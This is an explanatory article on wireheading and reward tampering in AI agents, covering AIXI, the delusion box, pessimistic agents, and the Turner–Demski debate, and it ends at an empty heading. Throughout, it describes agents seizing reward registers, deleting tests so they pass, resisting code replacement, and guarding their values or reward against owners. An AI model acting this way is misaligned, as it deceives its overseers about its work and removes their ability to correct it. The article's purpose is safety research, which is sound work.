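# Wireheading, observation-utility maximisation, and subagents with fixed objectives

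## Agents, rewards and utility functions

In artificial intelligence, an agent wireheads when it interferes with the process that measures or delivers its reward instead of doing the work that the reward should encourage. An agent is any system that takes in observations and picks actions. A reward is a number that the agent receives with each observation, which its designers intend as a measure of how well the agent is doing. The number can fail to match the agent's performance, because a capable enough agent may find it easier to obtain the number than to do the work.

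In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey argued that reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning based on rewards, can in the real world only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this goal does not match human goals. His alternative starts from the observation-utility maximiser, which judges possible futures with its own utility function, a rule that assigns a value to histories or to states of the world. Other designs divide a system into parts called subagents, each pursuing its own objective, which is fixed in advance.

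### The interaction loop

Marcus Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes the loop on which most of this theory rests. Time runs in cycles. In cycle $k$ the agent puts out an action $a_k$. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, responds with an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, and the next cycle begins. The full record of actions, observations and rewards so far is the interaction history:

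$$h_k = a_1 o_1 r_1\, a_2 o_2 r_2 \ldots a_k o_k r_k$$

A policy is a rule that takes the history so far and returns the next action. Many textbook methods assume that a compact description of the present situation contains everything relevant to the future. Hutter's model instead treats the entire history as the agent's situation, so no situation occurs twice in the agent's lifetime.

The owners of a hypothetical robot want it to keep one room clean. It has wheels, a brush and an arm. In each cycle, a camera photographs the floor, and a scoring program scores the picture from 0 (dirt everywhere) to 1 (no dirt in view). The scoring program writes this number into a memory register, a small storage cell. A separate planning program receives the picture, reads the register and chooses the robot's next movement. The picture and the number are its only inputs, so it has no direct access to the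 state of the floor, which is what the owners care about. In the notation of the loop, $a_k$ is the movement, $o_k$ is the picture and $r_k$ is the number in the register.

### The reward-maximising rule

A reward-maximising agent picks the action that it predicts will bring the most reward over the cycles to come. To do this it needs a world model, an internal account of how the environment works and what state it is in. The world model supplies a probability $P$ for each sequence of observations and rewards that might follow a given sequence of actions. If $m$ is the last cycle that the agent plans for, Hutter's rule is, in slightly simplified notation:

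$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{o_{k+1} r_{k+1}}\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,(r_k+\dots+r_m)\;P(o_k r_k\ldots o_m r_m \mid h_{k-1},\,a_k\ldots a_m)$$

In words, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected sum of future rewards. The bracket adds up the rewards along one possible future, and $P$ weights that future by its probability given the history so far. Each $\sum$ averages over what the environment might send back. Each $\max$ stands for a later choice, in which the agent picks the best action given what it has observed by then. The sums and maxima must alternate in chronological order, like moves and replies in a chess program's search.

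Hutter uses chess to explain why the rule sums over many cycles. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 when it wins a game and 0 at every other move. An agent that looked only at the next reward would have no reason to prefer one opening move to another. Even with finer rewards, such as a count of the pieces on the board, an agent that planned only one move ahead would play very badly.

In an example from Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an agent chooses in every cycle between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky action with a reward of 2. The risky action has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$, so later rewards count for less. An agent that always takes the safe action has an expected total of $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots = 1$. For an agent that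 always takes the risky action, the first reward contributes $2\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac12$, the second contributes $2\cdot\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac18$, and the whole series sums to $\tfrac23$, so always taking the risky action is worse even though its reward per cycle is larger.

Observations and rewards both appear under the rule's summation signs, but only the rewards appear in the bracket. The formula has no term for the floor, so a picture of a dirty floor affects the cleaning robot's plan only as evidence about what numbers the register will hold later.

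### AIXI

The rule does not specify where $P$ comes from. Hutter's answer is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment. It treats each program $q$ that could have produced the perceptions so far as a hypothesis about the world. Each program starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler explanations count for more. AIXI discards a program as soon as it fails to reproduce the history, then applies the reward-maximising rule to the mixture that remains. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent achieves a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments with these weights, although another agent may do better in a particular environment.

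AIXI is incomputable, so no computer can run it, but researchers have built approximations. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reports that one of them learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules. AIXI's optimality is also limited, because its weights depend on the choice of programming language, or more generally of prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that with a badly chosen prior, AIXI may never settle into acting optimally in its environment. AIXI is still a useful test case for wireheading. Its predictions and plans are about as good as theory can make them, so if it does something its designers would hate, the first thing to check is the goal they gave it.

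### Reward from outside, utility from within

Hutter deliberately put the reward outside the agent. He reasoned that humans will eventually be part of the environment and want to dictate to the agent what is good and what is wrong. This is convenient for them because, for example, the owner of a cleaning robot can reward it for a tidy room without writing down what "tidy" means. Some researchers go further and hold that reward is enough in principle. Wyeth and Hutter cite Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a received number. They add that the theorems about which preferences a sum of rewards can represent typically assume that the present state contains all the relevant information. Their own setting uses full histories and drops this assumption.

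An agent with a utility function does the valuing internally, applying the function during planning to each future that its world model predicts. This requires only a small formal change, replacing the bracket $(r_k+\dots+r_m)$ with $U(h_m)$, the value that the function $U$ assigns to the whole predicted history. Wyeth and Hutter generalise AIXI in this way because the original models only agents that maximise an external reward signal. They recover the usual sum of rewards as a special case.

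That special case causes confusion because a reward-maximising agent also has a utility function, in the thin sense that it values each history by adding up the reward entries. Hutter's 2003 paper uses the word "utility" for the sum of future rewards. The two kinds of agent differ in how they value a future. A reward maximiser goes by the numbers that will appear in the register. An agent with a richer utility function applies a rule it already holds to a description of what would happen, and that description need not include the register.

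Two ten-cycle histories illustrate the difference. The register holds 1 in every cycle of both, but the pictures show a bare floor in the first history and a floor covered in crumbs in the second. The rewards sum to 10 in each, so a reward-maximising robot is indifferent between them. A utility function that grants one point for every picture of a bare floor assigns 10 to the first history and 0 to the second.

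A utility function can also range over states of the world instead of the pictures. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses the term "utility agents" for systems whose utility function assigns a number to the environment's state, as the agent represents it internally. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* likewise distinguishes agents whose only goal is expected reward from a future design whose utility function encodes value for states of affairs. For the robot, such a function would evaluate the floor itself, and the robot would use the pictures as evidence about the floor.

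The main drawback of utility agents, according to the 2016 paper, is that somebody has to write the utility function. This is a serious problem. Most people can tell whether a room is clean, but few could define cleanliness as a rule over camera images, let alone over the positions of physical objects. Dewey's abstract already suggests a way around this problem, using agents that start out ignorant of the right utility function and learn it, provided that their designers tell them what counts as evidence about it.

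### Wireheading and reward hacking

Reward hacking covers every way of gaining reward that the designers did not intend. Wireheading is the kind of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with how the reward is measured or delivered. If the cleaning robot sweeps the crumbs under a rug, it is reward hacking but not wireheading. The camera, the scoring program and the register all work as before, and the picture does show a floor without dirt, but the designers did not account for rugs. The robot would be wireheading if it taped a photograph of a clean floor over the lens, altered the scoring program so that every picture scored 1, or wrote a 1 into the register.

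The remedies also differ. A more careful scoring program, perhaps one that also weighs the contents of the dustbin, might detect the trick with the rug, but it wouldn't stop a robot from writing to the register directly, because the number in the register would then no longer depend on the scoring program.

Real software provides examples both of wireheading and of exploiting a reward without wireheading. In 2016 an OpenAI agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle through three targets because this earned more points than finishing the race. It did not tamper with the game's scoring. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolutionary search, was given a test that compared a program's output with a file of expected output. It passed the test by deleting the file. This fits the definition of wireheading because it disabled the measurement, although GenProg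 found the deletion through search, not by planning to defeat the test.

The border is not perfectly sharp. A robot can keep dirt out of its camera's view by pushing it into a corner the camera doesn't cover, or by nudging the camera until that corner drops out of view. Only the second method involves touching the camera, but both leave the owner with the same dirty corner.

The term "wireheading" goes back to experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) recounts how a rat pushed a bar that sent current through a wire to the reward centre of its brain. Larry Niven's science fiction of the late 1960s turned this into the "wirehead", a person with such an implant and usually a short life expectancy. AI researchers then borrowed the term for agents that tamper with their own reward signal.

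### Parts that lie in the world

Hutter's formal model separates the agent from its environment. Each is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. One shared tape carries the actions and another carries the observations and rewards. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot access.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this separation with Alexei, a character playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and never has to think about his own brain. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic" and count AIXI among them. Their second character, Emmy, lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She is made of the same material as everything around her, she is too small to hold a complete model of the environment, and no fixed set of channels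 marks the boundary between her and it.

A physical cleaning robot is in Emmy's position. Its arm can reach its camera. Its scoring program is a file on a disk, possibly on the same computer that runs the planning program, and other software may be able to overwrite the contents of its register. The robot can therefore act on the crumbs and also on the equipment that converts a picture of crumbs into a reward.

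The reward-maximising rule applies to such actions unchanged. The camera, the scoring program and the register are all parts of the planning program's environment, and a world model that predicts rewards well will include them and what happens to them. This is also true in Hutter's model, despite its private tapes. AIXI's mixture contains programs that describe worlds in which a certain arm movement sets the register to 1 from then on, and the rule assesses that movement like any other, by the rewards that follow.

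The planning program is also a file on the robot's computer, and any utility function it uses is stored there with it, so an action that changes files on the computer might change what the robot will pursue later. AIXI cannot represent a situation like this, in which the agent is part of its environment. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI considers only computable environments and is itself incomputable, so no environment in its mixture contains AIXI. They cite a 2025 extension of the theory that relaxes this restriction.

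Hutter himself raised the question of tampering in a 2012 overview. He imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain and a reward that combines its battery level, the condition of its body and a teacher's evaluations. He asked, among other questions about its behaviour in human society, whether the robot would "take drugs", meaning hack its reward system. He tentatively answered "likely no", reasoning that the robot would die as a result and so collect little reward in the long run.

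## Why a reward-maximising agent would seize its reward

Hutter's tentative answer, that a robot would probably not hack its reward system, assumes that the hack would kill it. Drugs can kill people, but writing a 1 into a reward register does a robot no damage. Without Hutter's assumption the prediction reverses. The argument that the agent would seize its reward has four premises:

1. The agent picks the actions that it expects to bring the most received reward.
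2. Some of those actions can affect the reward channel, meaning the equipment and people that measure and deliver the reward.
3. The agent's world model predicts these effects.
4. Seizing the channel brings more reward than doing the task.

If all four premises hold, the agent seizes the channel because it expects more reward from doing so, which is the same reason it would otherwise sweep the floor. AIXI satisfies the first premise by definition. Researchers dispute whether systems trained with rewards satisfy it, because a reward can shape a system's behaviour in training without becoming its goal. The other premises depend on circumstances. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, therefore studies when an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward process, meaning that tampering would help it achieve a goal it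 already has.

Dewey's case against reward-maximising agents starts from the first premise. Designers can arrange for reward to follow good work, but the agent does the work only as a means to the reward. If its owners began to reward it for crumbs, the cleaning robot would learn to scatter them. Dewey concluded that very capable agents of this kind would often pursue goals that conflict with people's.

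### Access to the channel

The premise about access is false for many programs. A chess program can only output moves, and unless the software has a bug, no series of moves can change the rule for counting its wins.

A machine that acts in the physical world is harder to keep away from its reward. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, expect any real-world agent to have a great deal of control over its immediate surroundings, including its own inputs. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, points out in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* that whatever number the designers want the agent to increase, some physical system has to carry that number to it.

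Designers can make this system harder for the agent to reach. The cleaning robot's owners could run the scoring program on a locked computer in another building. The robot could then no longer alter the program, but it could still tape a photograph over its own lens. A more capable robot might persuade the person with the key to open the door.

### What the rewards are evidence of

A chess program doesn't have to learn how its moves affect the board, because its programmers supply the rules. Cohen says in the interview that nobody can supply such a model of the real world, so an agent that acts there has to learn from experience how its actions affect its reward. That experience will fit more than one explanation of how they do.

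*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes two world models that a reward-maximising agent might consider. Both contain a very accurate model of the real world, in which the agent's actions take effect. In the device model, the reward equals whatever number somebody enters at a certain keyboard in Oxford, or a simple function of what a certain camera records. In the satisfaction model, the reward equals the operators' satisfaction with the agent's behaviour. As long as the operators type honest scores, both models predict the same rewards. But if the agent took over the keyboard, the device model would predict a high reward and the satisfaction model a low one.

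Cohen and Hutter give a simpler example for general readers in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that reports how good the world is. A camera films the display, and the agent receives the number the camera sees as its reward. The agent can test whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees by putting a piece of paper with a different number between them. It will receive the number on the paper. This refutes the model in which the reward depends on the number on the box, and from then on the agent tries to maximise the number the camera sees.

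In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied its designers, and that no observation can refute this conclusion.

The test can also be cheap. Suppose that the cleaning robot's owners type its score by hand, that the robot gives the two models equal probability, and that it expects 0.7 per cycle for cleaning under either. Seizing the keyboard would bring 1 per cycle under the device model and 0.1 under the satisfaction model. The robot plans for 100 cycles and has three options:

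| Plan | Device model | Satisfaction model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean throughout | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Seize the keyboard throughout | 100 | 10 | 55 | 10 |
| Seize it for one cycle, then do what the result favours | 100 | 69.4 | 84.7 | 69.4 |

Seizing the keyboard for good, without a test, has a lower expected reward than cleaning. Testing first is much better than either, because the robot loses only 0.6 points if its guess is wrong. These figures assume that the robot can give the keyboard back and that its owners don't switch it off for trying.

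Cohen and Hutter's reply is a pessimistic agent, which plans for the worst case. It ranks its world models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a fixed share $\beta$. It then follows the policy

$$\pi^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

where $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$ is the set of models it has kept and $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is true, with later rewards counting for less. In the table, this means choosing the plan with the highest number in the last column, so a pessimistic robot cleans throughout.

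Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent sometimes lets a mentor, who may be a human, choose the action. It is more likely to defer when it thinks the mentor might earn much more reward. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least about as well as the mentor's, while the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. They also prove that designers can make the agent very unlikely to cause an unprecedented event, even if they cannot specify the event, provided the event falls within a suitable complexity class. However, the agent is intractable to compute.

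The theorems do not establish that a pessimistic agent avoids wireheading. Cohen and Hutter argue for this informally, and they recommend taking the worrying half of the argument more seriously than the reassuring half. The reassuring half holds only if the agent keeps the satisfaction model, which it may not. As long as the robot leaves the keyboard alone, both models predict the same rewards, so the evidence never changes the ratio of their probabilities, which comes from the prior. Under AIXI's prior, a satisfaction model ten bits longer than the device model would have $2^{-10}$ times its weight, so if there were no other models its probability would be 1/1025. An agent with $\beta = 0.99$ would drop the satisfaction model and seize the keyboard. It would keep the model only if $\beta$ were above 0.999.

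Another approach is to make the agent discard the dangerous world models. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) describes BoMAI, an agent that works in episodes and interacts with the contents of a room. The design penalises world models for the memory they use, and tracking the outside world as well as the room takes more memory than tracking the room alone. A large enough penalty should therefore make BoMAI dismiss models in which it could raise its reward during an episode by changing something outside. The penalty alone would not stop BoMAI from tampering with a keyboard inside the room.

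Some agents may never learn what they would gain by controlling their reward channel. In *AIXIJS*, a thesis that presents small-scale versions of AIXI in JavaScript, Aslanides (2016) gave one agent a strong prior belief that the squares around it were traps. The agent would lose 5 points per step for ever in a trap but only 1 point per step while waiting in its corner, so it waited for the whole simulation and never discovered that there were no traps. A robot that believed as strongly that tampering with its reward register would lower its reward would leave the register alone.

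### When seizing pays more

Seizing the channel takes time. Suppose that the robot receives a reward of 0.9 per cycle for cleaning, needs 5 cycles without reward to reach the register, and gets 1 per cycle after that. If it plans $n$ cycles ahead, seizing the register yields more reward when $n-5>0.9n$, or $n>50$. A robot that plans ten cycles ahead therefore keeps cleaning. Cohen and colleagues discuss this short-sightedness, or myopia, as one way to avoid the problem, but have concerns about it. A myopic agent is also bad at legitimate tasks that take a long time to produce reward.

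The owners may also catch the robot on its way to the register and switch it off for good. If the chance of this is 20%, seizing the register has an expected total reward of $0.8(n-5)$, which is less than the $0.9n$ from cleaning for every $n$. Cleaning is better because the robot's 0.8 chance of success is lower than the 0.9 reward it gets per cycle for cleaning. If the robot could raise its chance of success above 90% and planned far enough ahead, it would again have a reason to seize the register.

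Aslanides built a demonstration with no such obstacles. An agent moves around a grid looking for a dispenser that gives rewards. One square lets it modify its sensors so that every reward it perceives becomes about $10^{16}$, the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it searches for the dispenser normally until that square is within six steps, then heads straight for the square. Afterwards it does nothing useful, since every action brings the maximum reward. Aslanides designed the grid to illustrate the argument, so the result doesn't show how often a real machine would find such an opportunity.

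### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau put the comparison between seizing and working in a general form. Their delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before it receives them. Everything outside the agent consists of this box and an inner environment. The agent's action has two parts:

$$a_k=\langle d_k,\,a^e_k\rangle$$

The second part, $a^e_k$, acts on the inner environment, which produces an observation $o^e_k$. The first part, $d_k$, is a program that the box runs on this observation, so the agent receives

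$$o_k=d_k(o^e_k)$$

The box's program initially leaves observations unchanged. Ring and Orseau treat the reward, a number from 0 to 1, as part of the observation, so a reward-maximising agent can program the box to set the reward to 1 in every cycle.

The agent does not know in advance that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and let $\bar r$ be the reward it expects per cycle without using the box. Ring and Orseau compare the value of trying to use the box with the value of leaving it alone:

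$$v_{\text{yes}}>P\cdot 1 \qquad\qquad v_{\text{no}}<P\,\bar r+(1-P)\cdot 1$$

The bound on the left counts the full reward of 1 if the box exists and nothing if it does not. The bound on the right is generous to honest work: it counts $\bar r$ if the box exists and the full reward of 1 if it does not. Using the box is certainly better once the left-hand bound exceeds the right-hand one:

$$P>P\,\bar r+1-P\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P\,(2-\bar r)>1\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

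An agent that gets no reward without the box ($\bar r=0$) will use it if $P$ is above 0.5. For $\bar r=0.5$ the threshold is about 0.67, and for $\bar r=0.9$ it is about 0.91. The more reward the agent gets from honest work, the surer it must be that the box exists. As $\bar r$ approaches 1, so does the threshold, because an agent that already receives the maximum reward has nothing to gain.

Ring and Orseau say that the agent uses the box "no later than" this point, and it may well start earlier. Suppose that honest work yields a reward of $\bar r$ whether or not the box exists, and that a failed attempt to use the box yields nothing. The agent then switches when $P>\bar r$, so for $\bar r=0.5$ the threshold is 0.5 instead of 0.67. If a failed attempt loses the agent no reward, any probability above zero is enough, as long as $\bar r$ is below 1.

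Ring and Orseau offer "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs, although they give proofs where they can. They also assume that the agent has explored enough for $P$ to become as high as the argument needs. Their threshold therefore marks when the agent would gain by seizing its reward, assuming it can find out about the box.

### Goals, predictions and knowledge

Ring and Orseau also give the box to three agents that maximise something other than reward. Each uses the same planning rule with a different utility function.

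The goal-seeking agent receives a utility of 1, only once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each cycle of delay halves the value. Let $l$ be the number of cycles that honest work takes, and let $s$ be the length of the shortest sequence of observations that would satisfy the goal. The agent uses the box once $P>2^{\,s-l}$, if not earlier. If a single picture of a bare floor satisfies the goal and cleaning takes eight cycles, the threshold is $2^{-7}$, or less than 1%. The agent is vulnerable because its goal is defined over observations, and Hibbard's model-based utility functions try to fix this by defining the goal over a world model.

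The prediction-seeking agent receives a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. The real world is complicated and causes prediction errors, so once the agent believes it has a box, it programs the box to produce a predictable sequence.

The knowledge-seeking agent wants observations that rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. It can learn little from observations it has programmed for itself, beyond the fact that the box exists, and they hide the inner environment, where there is more to learn. Ring and Orseau conclude that the best possible agent of this kind, one that already knows the true environment, will not use the box consistently. They expect an agent that must learn about its environment to behave similarly.

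They suggest on this basis that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the most suitable design for general AI. This is a large step, because the agent resists the box only because it values information, which gives it no particular reason to do a task such as cleaning a floor. Knowledge-seeking agents can also get stuck. Aslanides tested two that value unpredictable observations, and both became fixated on a source of random noise and stopped exploring. A third, which valued learning about the environment, explored normally.

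Ring and Orseau compare using the delusion box with human drug use, and find that the comparison fits some agents better than others. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations of the world, which blinds them. The reward-maximising agent only needs to change its reward, so it can still reason and receive information about its surroundings.

### After the seizure

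Dewey argued that an agent that has taken over its own reward would keep acquiring resources to protect that reward, even though it no longer needs anything from its owners. The agent maximises a sum of rewards over future cycles, and each reward depends on the register still holding a 1 in that cycle. A power cut, a broken camera or an owner altering the hardware would stop the rewards.

Cohen and Hutter take this reasoning to an extreme in their article for The Conversation. They argue that the agent would never stop trying to raise the probability that its camera sees a 1 for ever. It could always use more energy to guard against asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans, so it would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. They say this assumes that an agent can gain so much power and would beat humans in a direct contest. The argument also assumes that the distant future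 matters to the agent. With the weights of $2^{-t}$ from Wyeth and Hutter's example, everything after the tenth cycle is worth less than a thousandth of the total, so the agent would gain almost nothing by building long-term defences.

Ring and Orseau reach a related result with mortal agents. They place the agent's code in the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it. They then define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 in each cycle where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They argue that, under certain conditions, a reward-maximising agent with full knowledge of its environment behaves exactly like a survival agent with the same knowledge.

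The result depends on quite specific conditions. The environment can replace the agent's code only with a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action and makes the box output 0. The agent can also alter its reward without losing any information about the inner environment. It sets the reward to 1 while its original code is running, and the reward is 0 once the simpleton replaces that code. The reward therefore equals the survival agent's utility, which is 1 exactly when the code is intact. Since the two agents also plan equally far ahead, they choose the same actions.

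Ring and Orseau believe that the result holds more generally "under reasonable circumstances", but the choice of simpleton matters. If the environment could instead install a program that kept the reward at 1, the survival agent would still resist the replacement. The reward maximiser would have no reason to resist, because it protects its code only as far as its reward depends on that code.

For the other agents, survival can conflict with using the box. A goal-seeking agent that blinds itself cannot see threats coming, so it may first look for a safe state. Ring and Orseau suggest it could reach one by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeking agent has to accept prediction errors to learn what might endanger it. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, because it needs the code to choose informative actions, but keeping the code intact does not by itself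 achieve its goal, so it continues to investigate the world.

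## Whether trained systems aim at reward

Dewey wrote that reinforcement learners act to maximise their expected reward "by definition". This is true of AIXI, but it is much less clear for a neural network that learns from rewards, because nobody writes a goal into such a network. A training program adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, until its behaviour brings high rewards. The network may come to pursue reward itself, or something that went along with reward during training. Only a network that pursues reward itself satisfies the first premise of the wireheading argument.

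### What a reward does during training

REINFORCE, one of the simplest training methods, shows how little a network needs to know about its reward. In cycle $k$ the network receives an input $x_k$ and takes an action $a_k$. The training program then changes the parameters $\theta$:

$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta+\eta\,(r_k-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_k\mid x_k)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_k\mid x_k)$ is the probability the network gave to the action, $b$ is a running average of recent rewards, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that scales the change. The gradient, written $\nabla_\theta$, points in the direction that makes the action more likely. The parameters move in that direction if the reward is above the average and in the opposite direction if it is below.

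Suppose the cleaning robot's recent rewards average 0.6 and it receives 0.9 for sweeping up some crumbs. The difference of 0.3 makes it more likely to sweep when it next sees crumbs. The input $x_k$ may contain only the picture of the floor, so the network can learn to sweep without representing its reward.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner uses this mechanism to object to the wireheading argument. He argues that a reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that the trained system need not value the reward at all. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward, and he doubts that training will usually produce one.

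Turner's main example is an agent that learns to put rubbish in a bin. A person presses a button whenever it succeeds, and each press strengthens the computations that produced the success, such as those for recognising and grasping rubbish. Later the agent works out that the button causes these changes. Turner sees no reason for it to press the button, because training has strengthened its rubbish-related computations and has never rewarded a thought about the button. The agent also has a reason, given its current aims, not to press the button, since it can predict that doing so would train it to press the button again and put away less rubbish.

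Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for agents that pursue whatever accompanies reward. If an agent receives a reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that head for red objects just as much as it favours agents that want reward. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it.

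Another reply cites theorems that guarantee that certain algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner accepts the theorems but denies that their conditions hold in the real world. Value iteration, for example, keeps an estimate of the value of every state and repeatedly passes these values back to neighbouring states, so the agent would eventually set off for a huge reward far away, such as one from cocaine on the other side of the world. A robot that learns from its own actions gets no such information about rewards it has never received. If it has a one-in-a-million chance per cycle of pressing its reward button, it has only about a 1% chance of pressing it in 10,000 cycles of training. Turner grants that an early accidental press would make further presses more likely, and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict what pressing it would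 do.

In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay's objection to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, which adjust behaviour directly, without planning over a world model. He agrees that AIXI would wirehead, but thinks this has little bearing on practice because he knows of no real training process whose limit is AIXI. The pseudonymous writer Gwern disagrees about the scope, and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, according to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question that asks for proofs or experiments on the point.

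Some of this dispute arises because "optimisation target" can mean the target of the training algorithm or of the policy it produces. REINFORCE changes the parameters to raise expected reward, so reward is the algorithm's target in an ordinary sense. The resulting policy may still aim at something else, such as clean floors. Dewey's "by definition" therefore applies only to the algorithm.

Even if Turner is right about motives, the button is not safe. His essay quotes his colleague Quintin Pope as saying that an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to prevent changes to its values that it would not endorse. The robot would take the keyboard from its owners whether it wanted reward or wanted to protect its values, but in the second case it would keep cleaning afterwards.

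### Turner and Demski on the order of training

Turner raised his objection with Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, in a written exchange about wireheading. He guessed that the key claims in Dewey's paper were almost entirely wrong. Demski conceded the point about definitions and called Dewey's account a false explanation of why wireheading is a concern, then offered a different one.

Training can discourage a mistake only if the mistake sometimes leads to worse feedback. Demski argued that wireheading never does, because an accurate model of the process that delivers the reward will predict the reward at least as well as any other model of similar competence. Feedback therefore can't discourage a system from relying on that model. The device model and the satisfaction model in Cohen and Hutter's work illustrate the same difficulty, because honest scoring gives no evidence for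 one over the other.

When the scoring contains mistakes, the feedback even favours a network that pursues high scores over one that pursues clean floors. Suppose the camera cannot see under the sofa. The network that pursues clean floors spends two of every ten cycles cleaning there and receives no reward for them. The other spends all ten on the visible floor and earns more reward, so training strengthens its behaviour.

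Turner replied that designers can choose when to give rewards as well as what to reward. His example was an AI that comes to value making diamonds before it knows anything about its own training. By the time it discovers the training process, it already earns its rewards by making diamonds. Training then has little left to correct, so any computations aimed at reward itself might receive almost no reinforcement. Turner said this rebuttal was not conclusive, but he took it to show that training can make wireheading less likely.

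Demski disagreed, with low confidence. Some theory of large neural networks suggests that training moves the parameters only through a region where the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is close to linear. Each piece of training data would then push the parameters in roughly the same direction whether it came early or late. In that case, all the hypotheses are present from the start, including the one about reward, and the order of the evidence matters little. He thought this might apply more to language models than to reinforcement learning. He also accepted that fixing some values before a system is sophisticated enough to model its own training could be important, but he found it hard to imagine powerful tools for doing so.

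Turner answered that the argument proved too much, because an AI that cares about diamonds could also discover the training process and set its own learning rate to zero before the next update. With $\eta=0$, the REINFORCE formula leaves the network unchanged, so no later reward could make the AI care about reward. He also rejected Demski's picture of a system that weighs hypotheses about where its reward comes from, because he thought reinforcement learning shapes how a network acts and does not primarily teach it to predict reward. They had not agreed by the end of the exchange.

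The learning-rate example shows that order can matter, but only for an AI that has access to its own training settings. It provides little evidence about how much order matters in an ordinary training run. Much of Demski's argument also holds despite Turner's other point, because training would favour the network that ignores the sofa whether or not that network contains any hypothesis about reward. But a network that wants the visible floor to be clean would do as well as one that wants high scores. Demski's argument gives a reason to think that training cannot remove a reward-seeking system once it exists, but it doesn't show that training will produce one.

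### Weak and strong drives

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of hypothetical AI systems modelled on the human brain, expects such systems to want reward to some degree. In his model, the system considers thoughts and plans, and learned components estimate how good each one is. When a reward arrives, a process called credit assignment attaches value to whatever thought is active. The system can want reward only after it has formed a concept of reward and credit assignment has marked that concept as good.

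Byrnes distinguishes two drives that could result. A system with a weak wireheading drive wants a higher reward signal, other things being equal, while one with a strong wireheading drive would do anything to get it. He compares them to the human desire to feel good, which nearly everyone has but most people weigh against other things they care about.

Byrnes considers a strong drive easy to avoid, since credit assignment only has to attach value to something other than reward once. But avoiding a strong drive guarantees little, because a robot that cared 99 times as much about its reward as about the floor would have only a weak drive in his sense, yet would seize the register in almost any realistic situation. A weak drive is much harder to rule out. Byrnes speculates that designers might use tools for inspecting a network to find its concept of reward and disconnect it from the components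 that judge plans. He also notes that a system with a weak drive might modify itself into one with a strong drive.

In Byrnes's account, knowing that something would be rewarding is different from wanting it. He has never taken cocaine, and although he is confident that it would produce intense feelings, the thought of taking it leaves him mostly unmoved. People become addicted after using cocaine, not after reading about it. Similarly, a brain-like robot could predict that writing a 1 into its register would bring a high reward and still not want to do it, because it judges the plan by its present values. If it wrote the 1 once, by accident or as an experiment, credit assignment could change those values.

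Designers cannot solve the problem by training the system as thoroughly as possible, because of what Byrnes calls a Catch-22. The components that judge plans start out random, so the system needs rewards to acquire any useful goals. But if training continued until those components matched the reward perfectly, the system would value whatever brought reward, including tampering.

### Reward buttons

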